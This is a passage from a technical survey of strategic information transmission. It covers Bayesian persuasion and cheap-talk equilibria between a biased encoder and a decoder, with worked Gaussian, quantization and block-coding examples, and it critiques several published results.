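The encoder may instead want the decoder to respond more or less strongly to the source. A safety sensor, for example, might want a controller to react to only part of each measured change. Munif, Varma and Lasaulce study this kind of conflict in *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch*. The encoder wants the estimate to be aU, where a is a fixed number. For a source with mean zero, its expected cost is

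E[(aU − V)²] = a²E[U²] − 2aE[UV] + E[V²] = a²E[U²] + (1 − 2a)E[V²].

The code affects the encoder's cost only through E[V²], the variance of the estimate, which ranges from 0 if the encoder discloses nothing to E[U²] if it discloses everything. If a is above 1/2, the coefficient 1 − 2a is negative, so more variance lowers the cost and the encoder discloses everything. If a is below 1/2, it discloses nothing. At exactly 1/2, all codes give it the same cost.

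Full disclosure makes the decoder's estimate U, which differs from the encoder's target, aU, by (1 − a)U. Silence leaves the estimate at 0, which differs from the target by aU. With a source variance of 1 and a = 0.8, the encoder's cost is therefore 0.04 under full disclosure and 0.64 under silence. With a = 0.4, the costs are 0.36 and 0.16. The two costs are equal when a = 1/2. Partial disclosure never does better than both extremes, because the encoder's cost is linear in the variance of the estimate.

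Massicot and Langbort (2022), in *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)*, had already derived the same threshold for Gaussian (normally distributed) sources. The algebra holds for any distribution with finite variance, but requires the decoder to minimise squared error. A fixed bias in the encoder's target again only adds a constant.

### Several quantities at once

A source with several components gives the encoder more options, since it can reveal some combinations of them and hide others. Let U be a vector with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and suppose the encoder wants the estimate to be AU for some matrix A. The same expansion gives an expected cost of

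tr(AᵀAΣ) + tr(KΣ_V), with K = I − A − Aᵀ,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and Σ_V is the covariance matrix of the estimate. The encoder controls only Σ_V.

In every direction, the variance of the estimate must lie between zero and the variance of the source. In matrix notation, 0 ⪯ Σ_V ⪯ Σ. For a Gaussian source, some linear signal, possibly with added noise, produces any Σ_V that satisfies this condition. The encoder's problem is then a *semidefinite program*, which resembles a linear program except that the unknown is a matrix and the constraints limit its variance in every direction. Tamura formulated this program for Gaussian persuasion in 2018. The solution takes three steps:

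1. Write Σ_V = Σ^½ Π Σ^½. The constraint becomes 0 ⪯ Π ⪯ I, and the objective becomes tr(BΠ), where B = Σ^½ K Σ^½ is the *mismatch matrix*.
2. Since B is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, …, qₙ with eigenvalues β₁, …, βₙ. The objective is then β₁π₁ + … + βₙπₙ, where πᵢ = qᵢᵀΠqᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the encoder reveals in direction i.
3. To minimise the sum, set πᵢ to 1 where βᵢ is negative and to 0 where it is positive.

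The encoder therefore sends only the numbers qᵢᵀΣ^(−½)U, one for each negative eigenvalue. With a single component, B is (1 − 2a)σ², where σ² is the source variance, so the encoder sends a number only when a is above the threshold of 1/2.

Munif, Varma and Lasaulce illustrate the rule with A = diag(0.8, 0.2), so the encoder's goal is a strong response to the first component and a weak response to the second. The component variances are 1 and 1.5. If the components are independent, B = diag(−0.6, 0.9), so the encoder reveals U₁ exactly and sends no information about U₂. Its cost is 0.10, compared with 0.70 if it reveals nothing and 1.00 if it reveals both components.

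Now suppose the components have a covariance of 0.3. Revealing U₁ would then also give the decoder information about U₂. The eigenvalues of B become −0.578 and 0.878, and the encoder sends U₁ − 0.122U₂. The subtracted term reduces what the decoder can infer about U₂. Subtracting 0.2U₂ would make the signal uncorrelated with U₂ but also less accurate about U₁.

| Signal, with covariance 0.3 | Encoder's cost | Decoder's cost |
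|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.700 | 2.500 |
| U₁ and U₂ | 1.000 | 0 |
| U₁ | 0.154 | 1.410 |
| U₁ − 0.2U₂ | 0.136 | 1.560 |
| U₁ − 0.122U₂ | 0.122 | 1.508 |

The rule also covers an encoder that wants the decoder's estimate of a two-dimensional position to be rotated by some angle. A + Aᵀ is then 2cos(angle) times the identity matrix, so the encoder discloses everything if the angle is below 60 degrees and nothing if it is above.

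*Bayesian Persuasion with State-Dependent Quadratic Cost Measures* (Sayin and Başar, 2019) shows that any quadratic cost for the encoder reduces to a single matrix in the same way. In its deception example, the encoder wants the decoder's estimate of one quantity, x, to equal another quantity, y. Suppose x and y are independent, each with variance 1. Sending y alone tells the decoder nothing about x, so the encoder's cost stays at 1, and revealing x raises it to 2. The best signal is 0.618x + y, which lowers the cost to 0.382. The encoder can influence the estimate of x only by including some information about x, so the decoder's error in x also falls, from 1 to 0.724.

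For sources with finitely many values, the covariance program gives only a lower bound on the encoder's cost. Suppose U₁ and U₂ can each be only −1 or 1. The signal U₁ − 0.122U₂ then takes four different values, so the decoder can recover both components exactly from it. Sayin and Başar replace the program with an exact one over the smaller set of completely positive matrices. The exact program is hard to solve in general, but its semidefinite relaxation is exact when the source has at most four values.

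### A bias that only the encoder knows

The encoder's bias might vary from one message to the next. In *Information-Theoretic Approach to Strategic Communication as a Hierarchical Game*, Akyol, Langbort and Başar consider an encoder that wants the decoder's estimate of the source U to be U + θ. Only the encoder observes the bias θ. U and θ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Let r be the variance of θ and c the covariance of θ and U, both divided by the variance of U.

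The best signal is U + αθ, with

α = [√(1 + 4(r + c)) − 1] / [2(r + c)].

If the source and the bias are independent and both have variance 1, α is 0.618. The encoder's cost is 0.382 and the decoder's is 0.276. If the encoder sent its preferred estimate, U + θ, the decoder would halve the signal and both costs would be 0.5. If it sent U alone, its own cost would be 1. Putting less weight on the bias makes the signal more credible, so the decoder discounts it less.

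The decoder learns a lot even from a very biased encoder. With c = 0, the decoder's error rises towards half the source variance as the bias becomes more variable, but never exceeds that limit.

Akyol, Langbort and Başar state that α is always below 1 in absolute value and interpret this to mean that the encoder "never flat out lies". Their formula supports this bound only when r + c is positive. With r = 0.3 and c = −0.5, which their model allows, α is about 1.38, so the encoder exaggerates its bias.

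They also prove the linear code is essentially the only optimal one. For a fixed decoder error, the encoder does best when U − V is as negatively correlated with θ as possible. Applying a function to each of two jointly Gaussian variables cannot make their correlation stronger, and only linear functions keep it as strong.

*On the Interplay of Privacy, Persuasion and Quantization* (2025) adds an eavesdropper that tries to estimate θ from the signal. The encoder must keep the eavesdropper's squared error above a set level. In the example with unit variances, the signal U + 0.618θ leaves the eavesdropper with an error of 0.724. If the required level is 0.9, the best linear signal is U + θ/3. The encoder's cost then rises from 0.382 to 0.5, but the decoder's falls from 0.276 to 0.1 because the encoder has to put less of its bias into the signal.

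### Noise and the price of power

So far the decoder has received the signal exactly, and sending it has cost nothing. A radio transmitter faces noise and uses power. Let the channel add independent Gaussian noise with variance σₙ², and let the encoder pay ρ per unit of average power P = E[X²]. If the encoder wants the estimate to be aU and the decoder's error is D, the encoder's cost is

(2a − 1)D + ρP + (1 − a)²σ².

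If a is at most 1/2, the encoder has no reason to reduce D or to spend power, so it stays silent. If a is above 1/2, it weighs accuracy against power. The channel's capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/σₙ²) bits per use, and the data-processing inequality then implies that D is at least σ²σₙ²/(σₙ² + P). A linear signal reaches this bound. The encoder therefore minimises

(2a − 1)σ²σₙ²/(σₙ² + P) + ρP,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

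P = σₙ√[(2a − 1)σ²/ρ] − σₙ².

This is positive only if ρ is below (2a − 1)σ²/σₙ². At or above that price, the encoder sends nothing.

With a = 0.8, a source variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, the threshold is 0.6 × 1/0.5 = 1.2. If the weight on power is 0.3, the best power is √(0.6 × 0.5/0.3) − 0.5 = 0.5.

| Price ρ | Best power | Decoder's error | Encoder's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.289 | 0.336 |
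| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.707 | 0.589 |
| 1.2 or more | 0 | 1 | 0.640 |

The power falls continuously to zero as the price approaches the threshold, so an encoder facing a price just below it already conveys almost nothing. Munif, Varma and Lasaulce instead describe communication as collapsing at the threshold.

The threshold is lower if the decoder can observe the source for itself. *Quadratic Signaling Games with Channel Combining Ratio* (Sarıtaş, Stavrou and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case for a fixed bias, which again has no effect on the code. With the variances above, an encoder with a = 1 signals at any price below 2. If the decoder also sees the source through separate noise with variance 1, the encoder signals only at prices below 0.5, because the decoder already knows half of what it would learn from the signal.

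For vector sources, Munif, Varma and Lasaulce prove less. They assume the same sensitivity a for every component and derive a price below which a lower bound on the encoder's cost is smaller at some positive power than at zero power. They describe this as a necessary condition for informative signalling, but that doesn't follow, because the bound can lie below the encoder's true cost of sending nothing. For example, with a = 0.8, source variances of 4 and 0.01, and two channels with noise variance 1, their condition requires a price below 0.12, but the encoder could send only the first component, which is worthwhile at any price below 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. When all components have the same variance and all channels have the same noise variance, their condition is exact and matches the scalar threshold.

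### Why one-symbol codes are enough

Long blocks raised the firm's payoff from 0 to 0.298 at noise 1/4, but they don't help in the Gaussian case. Akyol, Langbort and Başar prove that when an encoder has a private bias and limited power, no block code of any length gives it a lower cost than sending U + αθ one symbol at a time, scaled to use all the available power. The weight α is the same as without noise, so the encoder needs to know the noise variance only to predict its cost.

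Their proof uses the channel's capacity, which limits how many bits any code can deliver, and a rate-distortion formula, which gives the lowest cost the encoder could reach with that many bits. The linear code has exactly this cost. In the example with unit variances and a power equal to the noise variance, the capacity is half a bit, and the costs are 1.19 for the encoder and 0.64 for the decoder.

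The result makes Gaussian signalling much more practical than the random codebooks described earlier. The devices don't need a long delay or a search for a matching codebook entry. The decoder's posterior also follows from Bayes's rule, so we don't need to prove that it stays close to a target.

When the decoder has its own observation and there is no limit on power or rate, the best signal is still linear. Neither player gains if the encoder also sees that observation, because the decoder can subtract whatever the encoder adds on account of it. With a power limit, seeing the observation helps, because the encoder can avoid using power to send what the decoder already knows.

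### Dividing a limited number of bits

*Semantic Rate Distortion and Posterior Design* (2026), by Akyol alone, extends the theory to vector sources over a noiseless link that carries R bits per symbol. If K_U is the covariance matrix of the decoder's error, the link imposes the constraint

log₂ det K_U ≥ log₂ det Σ − 2R.

The determinant, det, measures the overall volume of uncertainty, and each bit can at most divide it by four.

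The encoder uses bits only for directions in which a more accurate decoder estimate lowers the encoder's cost. For A = diag(0.8, 0.2) with independent components, it uses every bit to describe U₁. One bit lowers the encoder's cost from 0.70 to 0.25, and unlimited bits would lower it to 0.10.

When the encoder wants to reveal several directions, it divides the bits by *waterfilling*. For example, if A = diag(0.8, 0.6) and the components are independent with variance 1, errors in the first and second components cost the encoder 0.6 and 0.2 per unit of variance. The encoder describes only the first component until its remaining error falls to 1/3, which takes 0.79 bits. After that, a further bit would lower the encoder's cost by the same amount on either component, so it splits additional bits equally. With one bit in total, it uses about 0.90 on the first component and 0.10 on the second.

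The paper also compares encoders that observe different things. The table applies the paper's formulas to the earlier example with a private bias, where U and θ are independent with variance 1.

| Encoder observes | Encoder's cost, 1 bit | Decoder's cost, 1 bit | Encoder's cost, no limit | Decoder's cost, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only U | 1.250 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Only U + θ | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
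| Both separately | 0.786 | 0.457 | 0.382 | 0.276 |

The decoder does best when the encoder doesn't know its own bias. But if the encoder knows U + θ, both players do better when it knows U and θ separately. The last row also follows from the equations in the 2015 paper's proof. The closed-form expressions in that paper's theorem on compression don't match those equations. For example, the expressions imply that the decoder's error falls to zero as the rate grows, although it should approach 0.276.

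The 2026 proof states that block coding achieves the target error covariance, but it doesn't show that a self-interested decoder, using everything it receives, ends up with that covariance. The decoder might learn something the encoder meant to hide. This gap can be closed. The decoder could always use the estimate the code is designed to produce, so the error covariance of its best estimate is no larger than the target in any direction. The limit on bits prevents the determinant of this covariance from being smaller than the target's. The two matrices must therefore be equal, up to errors that vanish as the blocks get longer.

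The paper also remarks that the encoder's cost might not always fall as the available rate rises, because information in some directions harms the encoder. This could happen only if the encoder had to use every bit, but the rate is an upper limit, so the encoder can leave the extra bits unused, as the firm did.

Akyol also interprets the limited attention and computing time of language models as limits on rate. The theorems concern Gaussian variables and a decoder that computes exact posterior means, so applying them to language models is an analogy.

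### Different priors and imperfect reasoning

Two players with identical costs, who both want an accurate estimate, can still disagree if they start from different priors. Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021), in *Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder*, study an encoder that knows both priors and commits to a strategy first. Without noise, the disagreement is harmless as long as the players agree on which values are possible, because the encoder can send the exact value.

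When there is noise, the decoder uses its prior to decide how much weight to give the signal. Linear codes may then no longer be optimal, even if both priors are Gaussian. In one example, the encoder believes the source variance is 6.25, the decoder believes it is 0.25, the noise variance is 0.25, and each unit of power adds 1.5 to the encoder's cost. The best linear code gives the encoder a cost of 6.12. A code that sends only the sign of the source, always at the same power, gives it 5.90. Under the encoder's prior, the sign code uses slightly less power and leaves a smaller error.

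In a second example, the decoder overestimates the variance, believing it to be 3 when the encoder believes it is 1. The noise variance is 0.4 and the encoder can use a power of at most 0.1. The decoder would respond so strongly to noise that the best linear code is silence, with a cost of 1. Sending the sign lowers the cost to 0.94. When the two priors have the same mean, a linear encoder with a fixed power limit is silent only if

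1 − 2 × (encoder's variance / decoder's variance) > P/σₙ².

It therefore always signals if the decoder's variance is at most twice its own.

Kazıklı and colleagues conclude that the optimality of linear codes is not robust to differences in priors. Their examples show this for large differences, with variances that differ by factors of 25 and 3. In their simulations, the sign code performs better than the best linear code when the priors are very different. They also prove that, for Gaussian priors, the encoder's cost changes continuously as the priors move apart, so a small mismatch changes the cost only slightly. Part of the proof uses a code that first maps the source values so that they follow the decoder's prior. When the priors are close, this mapping changes the values very little.

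A nonlinear code might also reveal to the decoder that the encoder has a different prior, for example if the encoder announces a sign code when a linear code would be optimal under the decoder's prior. Kazıklı and colleagues suggest that an encoder might prefer a linear code for this reason.

Massicot and Langbort consider a decoder that makes mistakes in its reasoning. Its estimate can be anywhere within ε of the correct posterior mean, and the encoder prepares for the worst case. Suppose a = 0.8, the source variance is 1 and ε = 1. The encoder's cost is 1.64 if it stays silent and 1.36 if it discloses everything. It can lower this slightly, to 1.34, by revealing the source only when its value is above 0.67 or below −0.67. For values near zero, the benefit of disclosure is smaller than the extra harm that the decoder's mistakes could do.

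They also show that linear codes remain close to optimal, although the best one is hard to find when the source has many components. As the decoder's possible errors grow, the encoder reveals less, so the decoder's estimates become less accurate.

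## When neither side can commit

With b = 0.05, an encoder that cannot commit adds 0.05 to each report if the decoder takes reports at face value. A decoder that expects this subtracts 0.05, so the encoder adds 0.10, and so on. Relabelling the messages doesn't help, because if each source value led to its own exact action, an encoder that observed 0.40 would send whichever message led to 0.45.

The firm does even worse. Like the base station, it wants the same response whatever it observes, so it can do no better than silence. When it reports on one project at a time, it gets 0 in every equilibrium, compared with 4/7 under commitment. An encoder with a fixed bias can do better because it wants an action only slightly above the source rather than the highest one available.

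### Why the source splits into intervals

In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, the source lies in [0,1], and the encoder's and decoder's favourite actions both rise with the source but never coincide. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium divides [0,1] into finitely many intervals. Sarıtaş and colleagues extend the interval result to any scalar source when costs are quadratic.

1. The encoder wants the action U + b. It prefers v′ if U + b is closer to v′ than to v, which means that U is above t = (v + v′)/2 − b.
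2. Every source value that leads to v is therefore at most t, and every value that leads to v′ is at least t.
3. The decoder's action is the mean of the source values that lead to it. If the source has a density, this gives v < t < v′.
4. The inequality v < t rearranges to v′ − v > 2b, and t < v′ rearranges to v′ − v > −2b. The two actions are therefore more than 2|b| apart.

Step 2 holds for every pair of actions, so the source values that lead to any one action form an interval.

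Sarıtaş and colleagues state the strict inequality for all sources, but the gap can equal 2|b| if individual source values have positive probability. For example, if the source is a fair bit and b = 1/2, an encoder that observes 0 is indifferent between the actions 0 and 1, so honest reporting is an equilibrium.

They also write the encoder's cost as (U − V − b)², so a positive b means that the encoder wants an action *below* the source. Comparing their formulas with the ones here requires reversing the sign of b.

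### The uniform source

Let the boundaries be 0 = m₀ < m₁ < … < m_N = 1. The decoder's action for each interval is its midpoint. At a boundary, the encoder must be indifferent between the two neighbouring actions, so m_k + b is halfway between them. Substituting the midpoints gives

m_{k+1} − m_k = (m_k − m_{k−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 when b = 0.05. Three intervals have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. Four would have a total length of at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, so they don't fit.

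| Outcome | Boundaries | Actions | Decoder's cost | Encoder's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interval (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Two intervals | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| Three intervals | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Full disclosure, with commitment | every value separate | U | 0 | 0.0025 |

Both players lose 0.0159 because the encoder can't commit. The best equilibrium conveys 1.40 bits about the source, however large the channel's capacity.

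For any positive b, the general formulas are:

- An equilibrium with N intervals exists if and only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. The largest such N is −1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b), rounded up.
- The boundaries are m_k = k/N − 2bk(N − k).
- The decoder's cost is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, and the encoder's is higher by b².

The first term of the decoder's cost is the cost with N equal intervals, and the second is the increase from making them unequal. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the range of b for which the best equilibrium has N intervals as 1/(2N(N + 1)) ≤ b < 1/(2N(N − 1)). For b between 0.042 and 0.083, an equilibrium can therefore have at most three intervals. When b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling.

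When the bias b is small, the best equilibrium has about 1/√(2b) intervals, and the decoder's mean squared error is close to b/3. Halving b therefore roughly halves this error. If the decoder instead took the encoder's preferred action, its squared error would be b², and halving b would reduce it by three quarters.

### Other sources and other biases

On an unbounded range, the number of intervals can depend on the direction of the bias. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2020) studies sources whose density has a concave logarithm, including uniform, exponential and Gaussian sources.

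For an exponential source with mean 1, the number of intervals is limited if the encoder wants an action higher than the decoder does by an amount b. Two intervals are possible only if b is below 0.5, and three only if b is below 0.209. At b = 0.05, the general bound allows up to eleven, but solving the equilibrium conditions one interval at a time gives a maximum of six. With six intervals, the lowest is 0.012 wide and the decoder's cost is 0.099.

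If the encoder instead wants an action 0.05 below the source, there is an equilibrium for every finite number of intervals, and one with infinitely many. In the infinite one, all the intervals have length 0.78 and the decoder's cost is 0.049, about half its cost under an upward bias of the same size. The falling density pulls the mean of each interval below its midpoint by the same amount, which offsets the downward bias.

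A Gaussian source has exactly one equilibrium for each finite number of intervals, whatever the bias, and also has equilibria with infinitely many. Even then, neighbouring actions must be more than 2|b| apart, which limits how much the encoder discloses. If the bias equals one standard deviation, the two-interval equilibrium separates only the lowest 1% of values from the rest, and reduces the decoder's error from the source variance to about 93% of it.

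The bias may also change with the source. In *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), the source U lies between −1 and 1, and the encoder wants the decoder's estimate to be ξU, with ξ above 1. Full disclosure is again impossible, and every equilibrium uses intervals. But the disagreement vanishes at zero, so the intervals near zero can be very short. With a uniform source and ξ = 1.2, one equilibrium has boundaries at ±0.42, ±0.18, ±0.07 and so on towards zero. Munif and colleagues use the more general result that an encoder whose favourite action is more extreme than the decoder's at both ends of the range can use infinitely many messages, while one whose bias always has the same sign can use only finitely many.

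An encoder whose ideal response is weaker than the decoder's can use fewer intervals. If the source U is uniform on [−1,1] and the encoder's ideal response is 0.8U, the boundary conditions allow at most four intervals, although the same encoder would disclose everything under commitment.

### Choosing an equilibrium and computing it

With a fixed bias, both players rank the equilibria in the same order, because their expected costs always differ by b². Kazıklı and colleagues prove that, for log-concave sources, an equilibrium with more intervals costs both players less. Their proof starts from an equilibrium with N + 1 intervals and moves an outer boundary until one interval disappears. Log-concavity ensures the cost changes in only one direction as the boundary moves.

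For other sources, an equilibrium with more messages can be worse for the decoder. In the paper's counterexample, the source is 0 with probability 0.8, and 2, 4, 6 or 8 with probability 0.05 each. The encoder wants the decoder's action to be 0.9 below the source. One equilibrium groups the values as {0, 2} and {4, 6, 8}, which gives the decoder a mean squared error of 0.588. Another groups them as {0, 2, 4}, {6} and {8}, which raises the error to 0.9. The third message separates 6 from 8, but 4 now shares a message with the much more common 0, so the decoder's action is far off when the source is 4.

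It also matters here that the bias is fixed. In the example where the encoder wants 0.8U, the bias varies with U. The source is log-concave, but the decoder's loss is 0.045 with three intervals and 0.049 with four. The encoder also prefers three.

The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the players will play the equilibrium they both prefer. One selection rule, known as *no incentive to separate*, rejects an equilibrium if an encoder with the lowest source value would do better by proving that value. With b = 0.05 and a source value of 0, the decoder would respond to proof with the action 0, giving the encoder a loss of 0.0025. In the two-interval equilibrium the action is 0.2 and the encoder's loss is 0.0225, so it would rather prove its value. In the three-interval equilibrium the action is 0.067 and the loss is 0.0003, so it wouldn't, and this is the only equilibrium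 that passes the test.

The players can look for an equilibrium by taking turns to best-respond. The decoder sets each action to the mean of its interval, and the encoder then moves each boundary to the midpoint of the neighbouring actions, minus b. If the three intervals start out equal, the boundaries move from 0.333 and 0.667 to 0.283 and 0.617, then to 0.246 and 0.579. Their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a quarter in each round. With b = 0, this is the Lloyd–Max algorithm, which engineers use to design quantizers.

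For a Gaussian source, Kazıklı and colleagues prove that the process always reaches the equilibrium that has as many intervals as it started with. For a bounded source, the process can lose intervals. If the uniform example starts with boundaries at 0.01 and 0.02, the encoder first stops using the lowest message, and the process ends at the two-interval equilibrium. The process never ends in babbling if it starts with at least two intervals and an informative equilibrium exists.

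Games with finite lists of source symbols and actions have no such ordering. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what an equilibrium may require with an example in which the source is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the decoder has four actions.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's utility, source 0 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Encoder's utility, source 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
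| Decoder's utility, source 0 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −5 |
| Decoder's utility, source 1 | −5 | −2 | 2 | 3 |

Under commitment, the encoder produces beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4 that the source is 1. The decoder responds with a₂ and a₃, and the encoder gets a payoff of 1. Without commitment, an encoder that observes 0 would always send the message that leads to a₂. But the decoder is indifferent between a₁ and a₂ at the first belief, and between a₃ and a₄ at the second. In the encoder's best equilibrium, the decoder randomises equally in both cases. Each message then gives the encoder a payoff of 1/2 whatever the source, so the encoder is willing to send both with the required probabilities.

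Babichenko and colleagues prove that finding the encoder's best equilibrium is NP-hard in general, and so is getting within a certain small constant of its value. Deciding whether any equilibrium gives the encoder more than babbling does is NP-complete, as is the same question for the decoder. Under commitment, a linear program solves the same games. Without commitment, each message must be optimal for the encoder at every source symbol for which it is sent, and the set of messages in use determines which deviations the encoder has available.

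The problem is easy in some cases. When the number of source symbols is fixed, a search is fast because the encoder never needs more messages than there are symbols. With two actions, the encoder either recommends its favourite action for each symbol or babbles, and checking which of these applies takes time proportional to the number of symbols. The problem is also tractable if the encoder's utility doesn't depend on the source. Babichenko and colleagues leave open whether three actions are enough to make the problem hard.

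### Sources with several components

Suppose the source is a vector and the encoder wants the action U + b, where b is now a vector too. The argument for scalar sources then gives a weaker condition. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2021), in *Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions*, show that any two equilibrium actions v and v′ must satisfy

2|(v′ − v)ᵀb| ≤ ‖v′ − v‖².

Two actions must be at least 2‖b‖·|cos θ| apart, where θ is the angle between the bias b and the line joining the actions. Actions that differ only in a direction perpendicular to the bias can be arbitrarily close, so the encoder can report exact values in that direction.

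In the simplest case, one component has no bias. Sarıtaş and colleagues point out that if the source is uniform on the unit square and the bias is (0.3, 0), the encoder can reveal the second component exactly and nothing about the first.

When both components have the same bias, the encoder can also reveal one quantity exactly. Let the source be uniform on the unit square again, and let the encoder report only the difference U₂ − U₁. If the difference is 0.4, the decoder's best estimate is (0.3, 0.7). All the decoder's possible actions lie on the line v₁ + v₂ = 1. The encoder's bias is perpendicular to this line, and no message can move the action off it, so the encoder gains nothing by misreporting the difference. This works for a bias of any size and halves the decoder's total error, from 0.167 to 0.083. With a bias of 0.05 in each component, coding each component separately with three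 intervals does better, with a total error of 0.032. With a bias above 0.25, separate codes convey nothing.

Kazıklı and colleagues determine when a linear code of this kind exists for two independent components with the same distribution:

- If one bias is zero, or if the biases are equal and opposite, it always exists.
- If the biases are equal, it exists only for distributions symmetric around their mean.
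- If the biases are nonzero and differ in size, it exists only for Gaussian sources.

For n independent Gaussian components with equal variances, the encoder can reveal everything except the component along the bias. The published claim that it can also reveal n − 1 directions for every symmetric distribution fails for three independent components uniform on [0, 1] with equal biases. When the first two components are equal, the expected sum is 1.25 if the third is 0.5 higher and 1.75 if it is 0.5 lower. The encoder could therefore raise the decoder's estimate of the sum by misreporting the differences between components.

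Suppose a device reports a hundred independent Gaussian measurements in one block, with the same bias on each. By the Gaussian result, it can reveal how far each measurement is from the block's average and withhold only the average. The decoder's error per measurement is then 1% of the source variance, whatever the bias. If the device instead encodes each measurement separately with two intervals, and the bias is one standard deviation, the error is about 93% of the variance.

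### Noise and the cost of exaggerating

A noisy channel can restore linear codes even for a single Gaussian value, provided that signal power is costly. Sarıtaş and colleagues consider a source with variance σ², noise with variance σₙ² and a price ρ per unit of power. They find three cases:

- If ρ is positive but below σ²/σₙ², there is exactly one informative equilibrium in which both strategies are affine (linear plus a constant), up to a change of sign in the signal.
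- If ρ is at or above that ratio, no equilibrium of any kind is informative.
- If ρ is zero, no affine equilibrium is informative.

The encoder adds the constant to try to shift the decoder's estimate. The decoder knows the equilibrium and subtracts the constant, but if the encoder left it out, the estimate would be too low. The encoder therefore uses extra power that has no effect on the estimate. If power carried no penalty, the encoder would always gain by adding a larger constant, so no constant would be stable.

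In the informative equilibrium, the decoder's cost is √(ρσ²σₙ²), and the encoder's is

2√(ρσ²σₙ²) − ρσₙ² + b²√(σ²/(ρσₙ²)).

With σ² = 1, σₙ² = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, the decoder's cost is 0.387 and the encoder's is 0.625 + 2.58b². If the encoder could commit to not adding the constant, its cost would be 0.625 + b². In the babbling equilibrium, its cost is 1 + b². The encoder therefore prefers the babbling equilibrium to the informative one if b is above about 0.49, although the decoder still prefers the informative one.

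### Long blocks without commitment

The firm can also get projects funded by reporting on many at once. Suppose it has ten projects and gives the investor a list of exactly five to fund. It lists as many good ones as it can and fills any remaining places with bad ones at random. Each listed project is then good with probability 0.877, just above 7/8, so the investor funds all five and refuses the others, which are good with probability 0.123. The firm gets five projects funded whichever list it sends, so it has no reason to lie. This is an exact Nash equilibrium, and it gives the firm 1/2 per project instead of 0. With a hundred projects, the firm can list 56, and as the number of projects grows, its payoff per project approaches the commitment value of 4/7.

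Le Treust and Tomala describe what such equilibria can achieve over a noisy channel. They consider joint distributions of the source symbol U, the message W and the action V that satisfy two conditions:

- V is a best response to the decoder's belief after W.
- The encoder can't do better with any other joint distribution of U and W that keeps the same frequencies of U and of W and satisfies I(U;W) ≤ C.

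The second condition limits the encoder's deviations because every entry in a long random codebook contains nearly the same share of each message. The encoder can change which source symbols get which messages, but it can't send "good" more often. The firm therefore has no reason to deviate, since it cares only about how many projects are funded.

The limit on deviations also removes the effect of a fixed bias. If the frequencies of the actions are fixed, so are their mean and variance, and the encoder can change its quadratic cost only through the correlation between action and source. A higher correlation lowers this cost. For a fine grid of source values and a channel with enough capacity, full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium outcome whatever the bias b.

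This may not suit the encoder. In the earlier example, where the source U has variance 1 and the encoder's target for the estimate is 0.4U, the encoder does better with silence than with full disclosure. Full disclosure still meets both conditions, because a decoder that expects an informative code would act on noise if the encoder sent it, and the encoder's cost would then be 1.16.

Le Treust and Tomala's theorem concerns *ε-Nash equilibria*, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. The payoffs of these equilibria converge to those of the distributions above when the block length grows first and ε then shrinks to zero.

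As stated, the theorem leaves out some equilibria in which the players use different codes at different positions. Suppose an investor can fund, reject or postpone each project. It gains 1 for funding a good project or rejecting a bad one, loses 9 for either mistake, and gets 0 if it postpones. The firm gets 1 when a good project is postponed, 0 when it is funded and −1 when it is rejected, and is indifferent about bad projects. The firm could report honestly on odd-numbered projects and say nothing about even-numbered ones, which the investor then postpones. This is an exact equilibrium over a perfect binary channel, with average payoffs of 1/4 for the firm and 1/2 for the investor. But the theorem's conditions allow the investor at most 4/9 when the firm gets 1/4, because they assume the firm can move good projects into the postponed group. It can't do this when the positions are fixed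 in advance. The theorem would cover this equilibrium if it also included all averages of the payoffs that meet its conditions.

*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) includes such averages in a related result. The encoder sees independent source symbols one at a time, and the decoder acts after each message, but the encoder does not observe the action. The decoder enforces a quota for each message. The approximate equilibrium payoffs are exactly the averages of the equilibrium payoffs in a one-symbol game with fixed message frequencies.

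Le Treust and Tomala conjecture that the order of the limits doesn't matter, so that exact equilibria in longer and longer blocks would lead to the same set of payoffs. The alternating code is a counterexample to the conjecture as written, since it is an exact equilibrium for every even block length. If the set includes averages, the question appears to be open. Exact equilibria can reach the commitment value in the case of the firm's list, but this relies on a perfect channel and on the firm's indifference between lists.

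In the one-at-a-time game, it does matter whether the decoder best-responds exactly. Jain notes that a decoder enforcing a quota must sometimes take an action that is not its best response. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos showed in 2022 that if the decoder must best-respond exactly after every history, repetition doesn't raise the payoff of an encoder like the firm above its one-shot level. This result doesn't refute the conjecture, because an encoder that sees the whole block before sending anything can offer a complete list, so the decoder has no quota to enforce.

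## When the decoder announces its rule first

A decoder that commits first can promise to enforce a quota even when doing so is not its best response. Its rule may assign an action, or a lottery over actions, to every channel output. The decoder chooses the rule by anticipating which signals the encoder will then send.

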